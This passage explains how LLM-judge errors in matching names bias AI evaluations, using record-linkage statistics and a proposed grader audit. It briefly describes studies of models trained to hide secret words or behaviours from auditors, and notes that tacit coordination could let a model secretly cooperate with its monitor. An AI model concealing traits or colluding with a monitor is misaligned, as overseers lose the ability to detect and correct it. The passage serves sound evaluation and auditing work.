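Kim and colleagues calculated the intervals by repeatedly drawing new samples of papers and new values for the judge's error rates. The correction barely changes the overlap rate for AI reviewers but nearly halves the rate for human reviewers. AI reviewers overlap 3.4 times as often as human reviewers before the correction and about six times as often after it.

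There is good evidence that AI reviewers overlap more, but not for the factor of six. That factor depends on the judge's specificity, which was estimated from three errors in 94 pairs. Three errors are consistent with a true error rate from about 1% to 9%. If the judge had made six errors instead, the corrected rate for human reviewers would have been zero.

The calibration sample also had no pairs of comments from two human reviewers, because the labels came from scientists' remarks about AI reviews. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the same error rates for human pairs without testing this, which is another case of shared calibration, here across kinds of reviewer instead of models.

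The sample was also probably harder than the full set. In 27 of its 94 dissimilar pairs (29%), the comments criticised the same part of the paper for different reasons. Among dissimilar pairs from two human reviewers, that share was about 9%, based on the corrected figures. If these are the pairs the judge confuses, its specificity on the full set was higher than 96.8%, and the correction removed too many human matches.

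### What wrong links do to later analysis

Statisticians who work with linked records have studied a similar problem since the 1960s. They usually link two files to estimate how a variable in one relates to a variable in the other, not just to count matches, and linkage errors distort those estimates.

John Neter, Scott Maynes and R. Ramanathan showed in 1965 that even a moderate number of wrong links can seriously bias an analysis of linked files. Scheuren and Winkler (1993), in *Regression Analysis of Data Files that Are Computer Matched*, explain the simplest case. Suppose one file holds people's incomes, another holds their spending, and each extra £1 of income goes with 50p of extra spending. If 10% of the links wrongly join one person's income to a random stranger's spending, those pairs show no relationship, so the linked file shows only about 45p of extra spending per £1. Dividing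 this result by 1 − *h*, where *h* is the share of wrong links, restores the true figure, here 45p / 0.9 = 50p.

The Rogan-Gladen correction likewise divides the gap between two models' scores by *J*, which takes the place of 1 − *h*. Under the 1965 assumptions, wrong links only shuffle the spending figures among people, so average spending is still right, but a judge's errors also change the average score.

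Lahiri and Larsen (2005), in *Regression Analysis with Linked Data*, gave an unbiased estimate for the case where each possible link has its own known probability of being correct. In practice, somebody has to estimate those probabilities. *Optimal Estimating Equation for Logistic Regression with Linked Data* (2017) describes a method that uses a clerical-review sample to account for the bias, much as an evaluator uses a calibration sample.

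The most useful lesson for evaluators comes from how record-linkage research has treated errors that are more common in some groups than in others. The 1965 model assumed that every record had the same chance of a wrong link and that every wrong partner was equally likely. Scheuren and Winkler doubted that the second assumption would ever hold. Later analysts often had only the linked file and returned to a constant error rate, which Zhang and Tuoto (2020) call a greatly simplifying assumption. More recent work, such as *Relaxing the Assumption of Strongly Non-Informative Linkage Error in Secondary Regression Analysis* (2025), lets the chance of a wrong link depend on the data.

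Grading errors can also distort a study of a model's knowledge. Suppose a model is right equally often about people from two countries, but the judge accepts a smaller share of the correct names from one of them. The evaluator would report a gap in the model's knowledge that comes only from the grading. A single correction for the whole test would enlarge the gap, so the evaluator needs the judge's error rates for each country.

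Missed matches cause a different problem, because the records that remain may not be typical. *A General Framework for Regression with Mismatched Data Based on Mixture Modeling* (2023) compares them to people who don't answer a survey for this reason. An evaluator who studies only the accepted answers, for example to see how confident a model is when it is right, leaves out correct answers that the grader rejected because of an unusual name, and the model may well have been less confident about those.

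Discarding doubtful cases has the same effect. Scheuren and Winkler give the example of an income study in which poorer people are harder to match by name and address, so keeping only the certain links would leave many of them out. They kept the two most likely matches for each record, with the probability of each, and adjusted the analysis for the chance that the link was wrong. An evaluator can similarly keep each doubtful answer in the data with its estimated probability of being correct, instead of dropping it or marking it right or wrong.

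## Name matching in safety evaluations and how to audit it

Safety evaluations test whether a model does something harmful or untrustworthy, such as stating falsehoods, revealing private facts or hiding what it knows. Several kinds of these tests depend on matching names, and the same grading error can make a model look safer in one test and more dangerous in another.

### Tests of false factual claims

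Developers report many of their safety tests in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. In the September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model declined to answer factual questions less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5. It gave more correct and more incorrect answers, and its net accuracy score was slightly lower.

In these tests, a false match makes a model look safer than it is, because the grader counts a false claim as a correct answer, while a missed match makes it look less truthful than it is.

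Grading errors have a larger effect when the score subtracts incorrect answers from correct ones, as the main AA-Omniscience index does. Suppose a new model answers 100 questions that the old one declined, and gets 50 right. These answers should leave the net score unchanged. But if the grader marks 5% of the correct answers as incorrect, it will count 47.5 correct and 52.5 incorrect on average, and the net score will fall by five answers. The new model would look less reliable only because the grader had more names to misjudge.

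*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's earlier card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results for three such tests. The model got 70.2% right on SimpleQA Verified, which uses the SimpleQA naming rules, and 70.8% on AA-Omniscience. The third test covers 12 languages and uses ECLeKTic, a set of questions based on Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language when Google collected them. Mythos Preview answered 12.1% of these questions incorrectly, the lowest rate of the models compared. People and places with an article in only one language often have no standard spelling in the others, so part of such an error rate may come from correct answers that the grader failed to match.

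In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) used a more lenient rule. They trained five models to reply more warmly and compared the models' errors before and after this training on four question sets, including 500 questions from TriviaQA. The judge, GPT-4o, saw the gold answer and a known incorrect answer. It had to mark a reply correct if any part of it agreed with the gold answer, and could mark a reply incorrect only if it agreed with the incorrect answer or directly contradicted the gold one.

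Under this rule, a reply that mentions several names has several chances to be marked correct. One question asked who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000. The correct answer is Alex Salmond, but a warm model answered with John Swinney, his successor. If it had said that both men resigned, the reply would have contained the right name and a false claim, and the judge could have used the rule to justify either grade.

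The original models' replies averaged 877 characters and the warm models' 734, so the rule may have slightly favoured the original models and made warmth look more harmful than it is. But when Ibrahim and colleagues adjusted for length, the estimated increase in errors fell only from 7.4 to 7.0 percentage points.

### Guessing what a model conceals

Researchers also train models to hide something and then test whether an auditor, usually another LLM, can discover it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models with three kinds of secret, each of which places different demands on the grader:

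- One model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever saying it. The auditor gets one guess. The evaluator must decide whether "golden" counts.
- Another model follows a coded instruction, such as to reply in Polish or to use only upper case. The auditor gets five guesses. "Write in capitals" should count for "use only upper case", although the two phrases share no words.
- A model that knows the user's gender denies knowing it. The auditor chooses between two options, so there is almost nothing to match.

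Extra guesses increase the risk of a false match. If a grader has an independent 2% chance of accepting each wrong guess, and one accepted guess counts as success, an auditor with five wrong guesses will succeed 1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6% of the time.

A false match in these tests makes a secret look easier to uncover than it is. The model then looks safer, because developers may believe an audit would expose a hidden trait when it would not. A missed match has the opposite effect.

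Traits are harder to match than words. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it does not disclose when asked. The behaviours include excessive deference to users, opposition to AI regulation and secret geopolitical loyalties. "Flattery" and "telling users what they want to hear" may both describe excessive deference. But "political bias" is probably too broad to count as a match for a secret loyalty to one country, so the matching rule has to state how specific an answer must be.

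The gold answer can also be wrong, because a model may not have learned the trait its makers intended. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check of 13 AuditBench models against preregistered criteria. A model had to show its trait in more than half of its replies to prompts meant to trigger it. It also had to show the trait more often than Qwen3-14B, an ordinary model, with the lower end of the 95% interval for the difference above 20 percentage points.

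Only seven of the 13 passed. An auditor who accurately described how one of the other six behaved might be marked wrong for not naming a trait the model barely showed. Cywiński and colleagues reduced this risk by first testing whether their models used their secrets. For example, they asked the model with the secret word to give hints about any word it liked, and checked that it chose the secret one.

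### Leaked and supposedly unlearned facts

A model can reveal personal facts from its training data, and developers sometimes try to remove such facts by further training, which they call unlearning. In tests for these leaks, a match between the model's answer and the true fact indicates a leak. A grader that misses a match makes the model look safer than it is, while one that accepts a false match reports a leak that did not happen.

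TOFU, a benchmark that Maini, Feng and colleagues published in 2024, tests unlearning with questions about 200 fictional authors. Researchers train a model on all the authors, make it unlearn some of them, and then ask about those. One measure is ROUGE-L recall, which is the length of the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in the model's answer and the gold answer, divided by the number of words in the gold answer.

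One of the gold answers is "The author's full name is Hsiao Yun-Hwa." If a program splits the words at spaces and ignores the full stop, four possible replies score as follows:

| Reply | Does it reveal the name? | ROUGE-L recall |
|---|---|---|
| The author's full name is Hsiao Yun-Hwa | Yes | 1.00 |
| Hsiao Yun-Hwa | Yes | 0.29 |
| The author's full name is Xiao Yunhua | Yes, in another romanisation | 0.71 |
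| The author's full name is Chen Mei-Ling | No | 0.71 |

A reply that gives the wrong name in a full sentence scores higher than one that gives only the right name, and the same as one that spells the right name differently. Searching for the exact name would classify the first two replies correctly but miss the third. An evaluator can instead search each reply for every known spelling and have a judge review any near matches. The matching rule must also cover partial leaks, since initials and an employer may be enough to identify someone.

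### Whether models choose the same answer

Some tests measure whether models that cannot communicate still make the same choice. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models, partly because AI agents may have to coordinate in emergencies such as search and rescue. The same ability could conceivably help a model secretly cooperate with a model that is supposed to monitor it.

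One of their questions offers Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, and rewards two players only if they choose the same place. The model must return an option from the list, so spelling is hardly a problem. The score is based on the coordination index:

CI = Σ *mⱼ*(*mⱼ* − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

where *n* is the number of answers and *mⱼ* is the number that chose option *j*. The index is the probability that two answers drawn at random are the same. Multiplying it by the number of options gives a normalised index, which for five options is about 1 if everyone chooses at random and 5 if everyone agrees.

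When people tried to coordinate on this question, they mostly chose Florida and scored 2.88. The models often chose whichever place was listed first. When the prompt recommended choosing an option unlike the others, the models nearly always chose Ontario, the only Canadian place, and scored as high as 4.96.

Spelling matters more when models can answer freely. An informal experiment gave five models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) 75 prompts, such as "A capital in Europe", and asked each to give the answer that the others would give. A program converted the answers to lower case, removed punctuation and compared the strings. Two models agreed on about 43% of prompts on average, calculated from the published totals.

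A single alias can cause more errors when a program compares model answers with one another than when it compares each with a gold answer. Suppose six models asked for a Chinese city write "Beijing" and four write "Peking". If "Beijing" is the gold answer, exact match misses four of the ten answers. If the program compares the answers with one another, it misses 24 of the 45 pairs, and the coordination index is 0.47 when it should be 1.

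The evaluator also has no gold answer to show what a name refers to. If two models answer "Springfield" when asked for an American town, they may mean different towns. The judge may also be inconsistent, matching the first answer with the second and the second with the third, but not the first with the third. Asking the judge to sort all the answers into groups avoids this inconsistency, and the evaluator can calculate the index from the groups.

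Finally, the evaluator must decide whether the models have to agree on the entity or on the exact word. In the informal experiment, the models were promised points only for identical strings, so answering "Peking" and "Beijing" would be a real failure to coordinate. In a test of whether two agents would go to the same city, that pair of answers would be a success.

Whether a missed match or a false match makes models look safer depends on the danger being evaluated. A missed match hides an agreement, which makes models look safer if the concern is secret cooperation. If the concern is that rescue agents will go to different places, a false match makes them look safer by hiding a disagreement.

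### When the event is rare

Many safety tests look for something that seldom happens. Suppose a model reveals a protected name in 1% of its replies, and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.98. The observed rate is

0.95 × 1% + 0.02 × 99% = 0.95% + 1.98% = 2.93%

In a test of 2,000 replies, the grader finds 19 of the 20 real leaks but also reports about 40 false ones, so about two thirds of the reported leaks are false.

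False matches also hide improvement. If the developer halves the true rate to 0.5%, the observed rate falls only from 2.9% to 2.5%.

The Rogan-Gladen correction would recover the true leak rate if the evaluator knew the grader's specificity exactly. Suppose instead that the evaluator estimates it from 200 harmless replies, and the grader wrongly reports a match in four of them. The 95% interval for the false-match rate then runs from about 0.5% to 5%. Across that range, the corrected leak rate varies from zero to about 2.5%.

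Reading every reported leak is much more effective. There are only about 59, and a careful reader would remove all the false matches, leaving the 19 real ones.

Missed leaks are rare, so they are hard to find by random sampling. Even if the grader's sensitivity were only 50%, a sample of 300 replies in which it reported no leak would contain 1.5 leaks on average. To estimate sensitivity, the evaluator can insert various spellings of the protected name into other replies and count how many of these the grader finds.

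The same arithmetic applies to false factual claims when a model is right 99% of the time. In this case, the false alarms come from missed matches, where the grader marks a correct answer as an error.

### How evaluators check graders now

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published a method for scoring models and assessing the grader at the same time. UK AISI's *LLM judges on trial* recommends a generalised linear model, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a prediction. For two tested models and right-or-wrong grades, it could take this form:

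log [*p*/(1 − *p*)] = *β*₀ + *β*₁*G* + *β*₂*M* + *β*₃*GM*

Here *p* is the probability that a grader accepts an answer. *G* is 1 for the LLM judge and 0 for a person, and *M* is 1 for model B and 0 for model A. The weight *β*₁ shows whether the judge accepts model A's answers more or less readily than a person does, and *β*₃ shows whether this difference changes for model B.

In the earlier romanisation example, people would accept 60% of each model's answers, while the judge accepted 59% from model A and 53% from model B. These rates give *β*₁ = −0.04 and *β*₃ = −0.24, so the judge is almost as lenient as people with model A but stricter with model B. AISI uses a Bayesian version, which gives a range of plausible values for each weight and so shows how uncertain the result is when there are few human grades.

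This form of the equation compares only acceptance rates, so a judge whose false matches and missed matches were equal in number would have a *β*₁ of zero. To detect such errors, the evaluator could add each answer's human grade as an input, which would show how often the judge accepts correct answers and how often it accepts wrong ones.

In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American research organisation, compared five ways of prompting a grader. They tested these on essays, biology answers, records of AI agents ordering DNA, and replies to harmful requests, all of which experts or trained annotators had already graded.

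The simplest method, a single prompt containing the whole scoring guide, did best. Its average error was 9 to 25 percentage points lower than that of existing automatic graders. Breaking the guide into smaller criteria and having software optimise the prompt both did worse. In a small pilot with three non-experts on each of two datasets, the best grader did at least as well as the people, for less than a thousandth of the cost. Dev and colleagues still advise developers to check their graders against subject experts before using them.

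They measured mean absolute error, the average gap between the grader's score and the human one. This measure suits essays and other graded scales but would be misleading for rare events. In the leak example, a grader that never reported a leak would have a lower error than the grader that finds 95% of leaks, because it would be wrong on about 1% of replies rather than about 2%.

Raw agreement has a similar weakness. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six LLM judges to assess the same replies in six languages. One judge, Command-A, gave the same verdict on whether a reply was a refusal in 99.89% of comparisons, yet Krippendorff's alpha was 0.00. Almost none of those replies were refusals, so the judge could be consistent by nearly always answering "no", and neither figure shows whether it would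 recognise a refusal.

Ibrahim and colleagues compared their judge's grades with human grades. Two of the authors graded 235 randomly chosen replies covering all the models and question sets.

| Graders compared | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The two people | 95.7% | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o and one person | 90.2% | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o and the other person | 86.0% | 0.73 |

The judge disagreed with each person two to three times as often as the two people disagreed with each other. With about 440,000 graded replies, random errors would largely average out. The more serious risk is that the judge treated warm replies differently from the originals.

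The published agreement figures combine both kinds of reply, so this cannot be settled from them. Even separate figures would have been imprecise. With about 118 replies of each kind, the margin of error for a difference in disagreement rates would be around eight percentage points, slightly more than the 7.4-point effect of warmth the study measured.

### An audit for a 2,000-answer test

The audit below combines methods from record linkage and research on LLM judges, and it is not an established protocol. Researchers have tried several of its steps on graders, but nobody seems to have tested the whole sequence. In an invented example, models A and B answer the same 1,000 questions about names, and neither declines any.

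1. **Write the matching rule.** Before grading begins, the evaluator decides how to treat aliases, former names, other scripts, missing detail and replies that give two names, with an example of each. Researchers have tested this step: Bulian and colleagues' raters agreed 92% of the time when they applied a written definition.

2. **Check the gold answers.** The evaluator looks up a random sample, plus every question on which both models gave the same supposedly wrong answer. Ho and colleagues showed the value of such checks when they had to discard 39 of 200 questions. Using the models' agreement to find bad gold answers is a reasonable shortcut, but it needs testing.

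3. **Grade the answers.** A program accepts answers that are identical to the gold answer after normalisation. An LLM judge grades the rest without being told which model wrote them. The evaluator saves the prompt, the judge's exact version and every verdict. Feng and colleagues have tested a grader that begins with the gold list in this way.

4. **Try pairs with known answers.** The evaluator gives the judge about 100 variants of correct names and 100 names of similar but different people, including several scripts. If a change to the prompt seems to help, the evaluator tests it on new pairs. Gopal and colleagues tested language models on such pairs, but the models were matching names, not grading answers.

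5. **Choose answers for people to check.** The evaluator samples accepted and rejected answers from each model. Rejected answers get a full check if they resemble the gold answer, use another script, or win acceptance from a second judge made by a different company. Census offices have tested similar sampling on linked records. For graders, the evidence covers how often judges share errors, not this particular design.

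6. **Have people grade the sample.** Two people grade each answer without seeing the judge's verdict or the model's name, and a third settles disagreements. Studies of graders often use two annotators. At the speeds of the census matchers, 560 answers would take each person between 10 and 31 hours.

Suppose the reviewers resolve every case and find these errors:

| Judge's verdict and type of answer | A: answers | A: checked | A: errors | B: answers | B: checked | B: errors |
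|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, identical to gold answer | 500 | 30 | 0 | 400 | 30 | 0 |
| Accepted, different wording | 150 | 75 | 3 | 150 | 75 | 3 |
| Rejected, marked for full check | 50 | 50 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 45 |
| Rejected, all others | 300 | 100 | 1 | 350 | 100 | 2 |

7. **Estimate the errors for each model.** The evaluator scales up the errors in each group, as in any stratified sample. Fiedler's experiments with LLM judges show why each model needs its own estimates.

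8. **Correct the scores.** Because people checked every group, the evaluator can subtract the estimated false matches from the accepted answers and add the estimated missed matches. Researchers have tested related corrections on LLM judges, though not on a test made up of names.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 65.0% | 55.0% |
| Estimated false matches | 6 | 6 |
| Estimated missed matches | 13 | 52 |
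| Sensitivity | 98.0% | 91.3% |
| Specificity | 98.3% | 98.5% |
| Corrected score | 65.7% | 59.6% |

After correction, the gap between the models shrinks from 10.0 points to 6.1. Model B's rate of false claims falls from 45.0% to 40.4%, mostly because the judge had rejected correct names in unusual spellings. The corrected gap has a margin of error of about 1.2 points because the number of human checks was limited. The margin widens to about 4.4 points if it also accounts for the choice of questions and treats the two models' results as independent.

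These margins assume that the judge made no errors on answers identical to the gold answer. Sixty error-free checks in that group cannot rule out a 5% error rate, so the evaluator's confidence in the assumption depends mainly on having checked the gold answers.

9. **Publish the error rates.** The evaluator reports the matching rule, the judge's prompt and version, the number of answers checked in each group, any unresolved cases, and both the raw and corrected scores. Sensitivity and specificity should appear separately for each model, with intervals, and for each script if there are enough answers. Ibrahim and colleagues published their prompt and agreement rates, which is already a large part of this step.

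For a leak test with 2,000 replies, the evaluator would change the sampling in step 5 and have people read every reported leak. Step 4 would need many more inserted names, because the ordinary replies would contain too few real leaks to measure sensitivity.

The evaluator can reuse the 560 human grades after changing the judge or its prompt, because the new version can grade the same answers at little cost. Each new model tested still needs its own sample.
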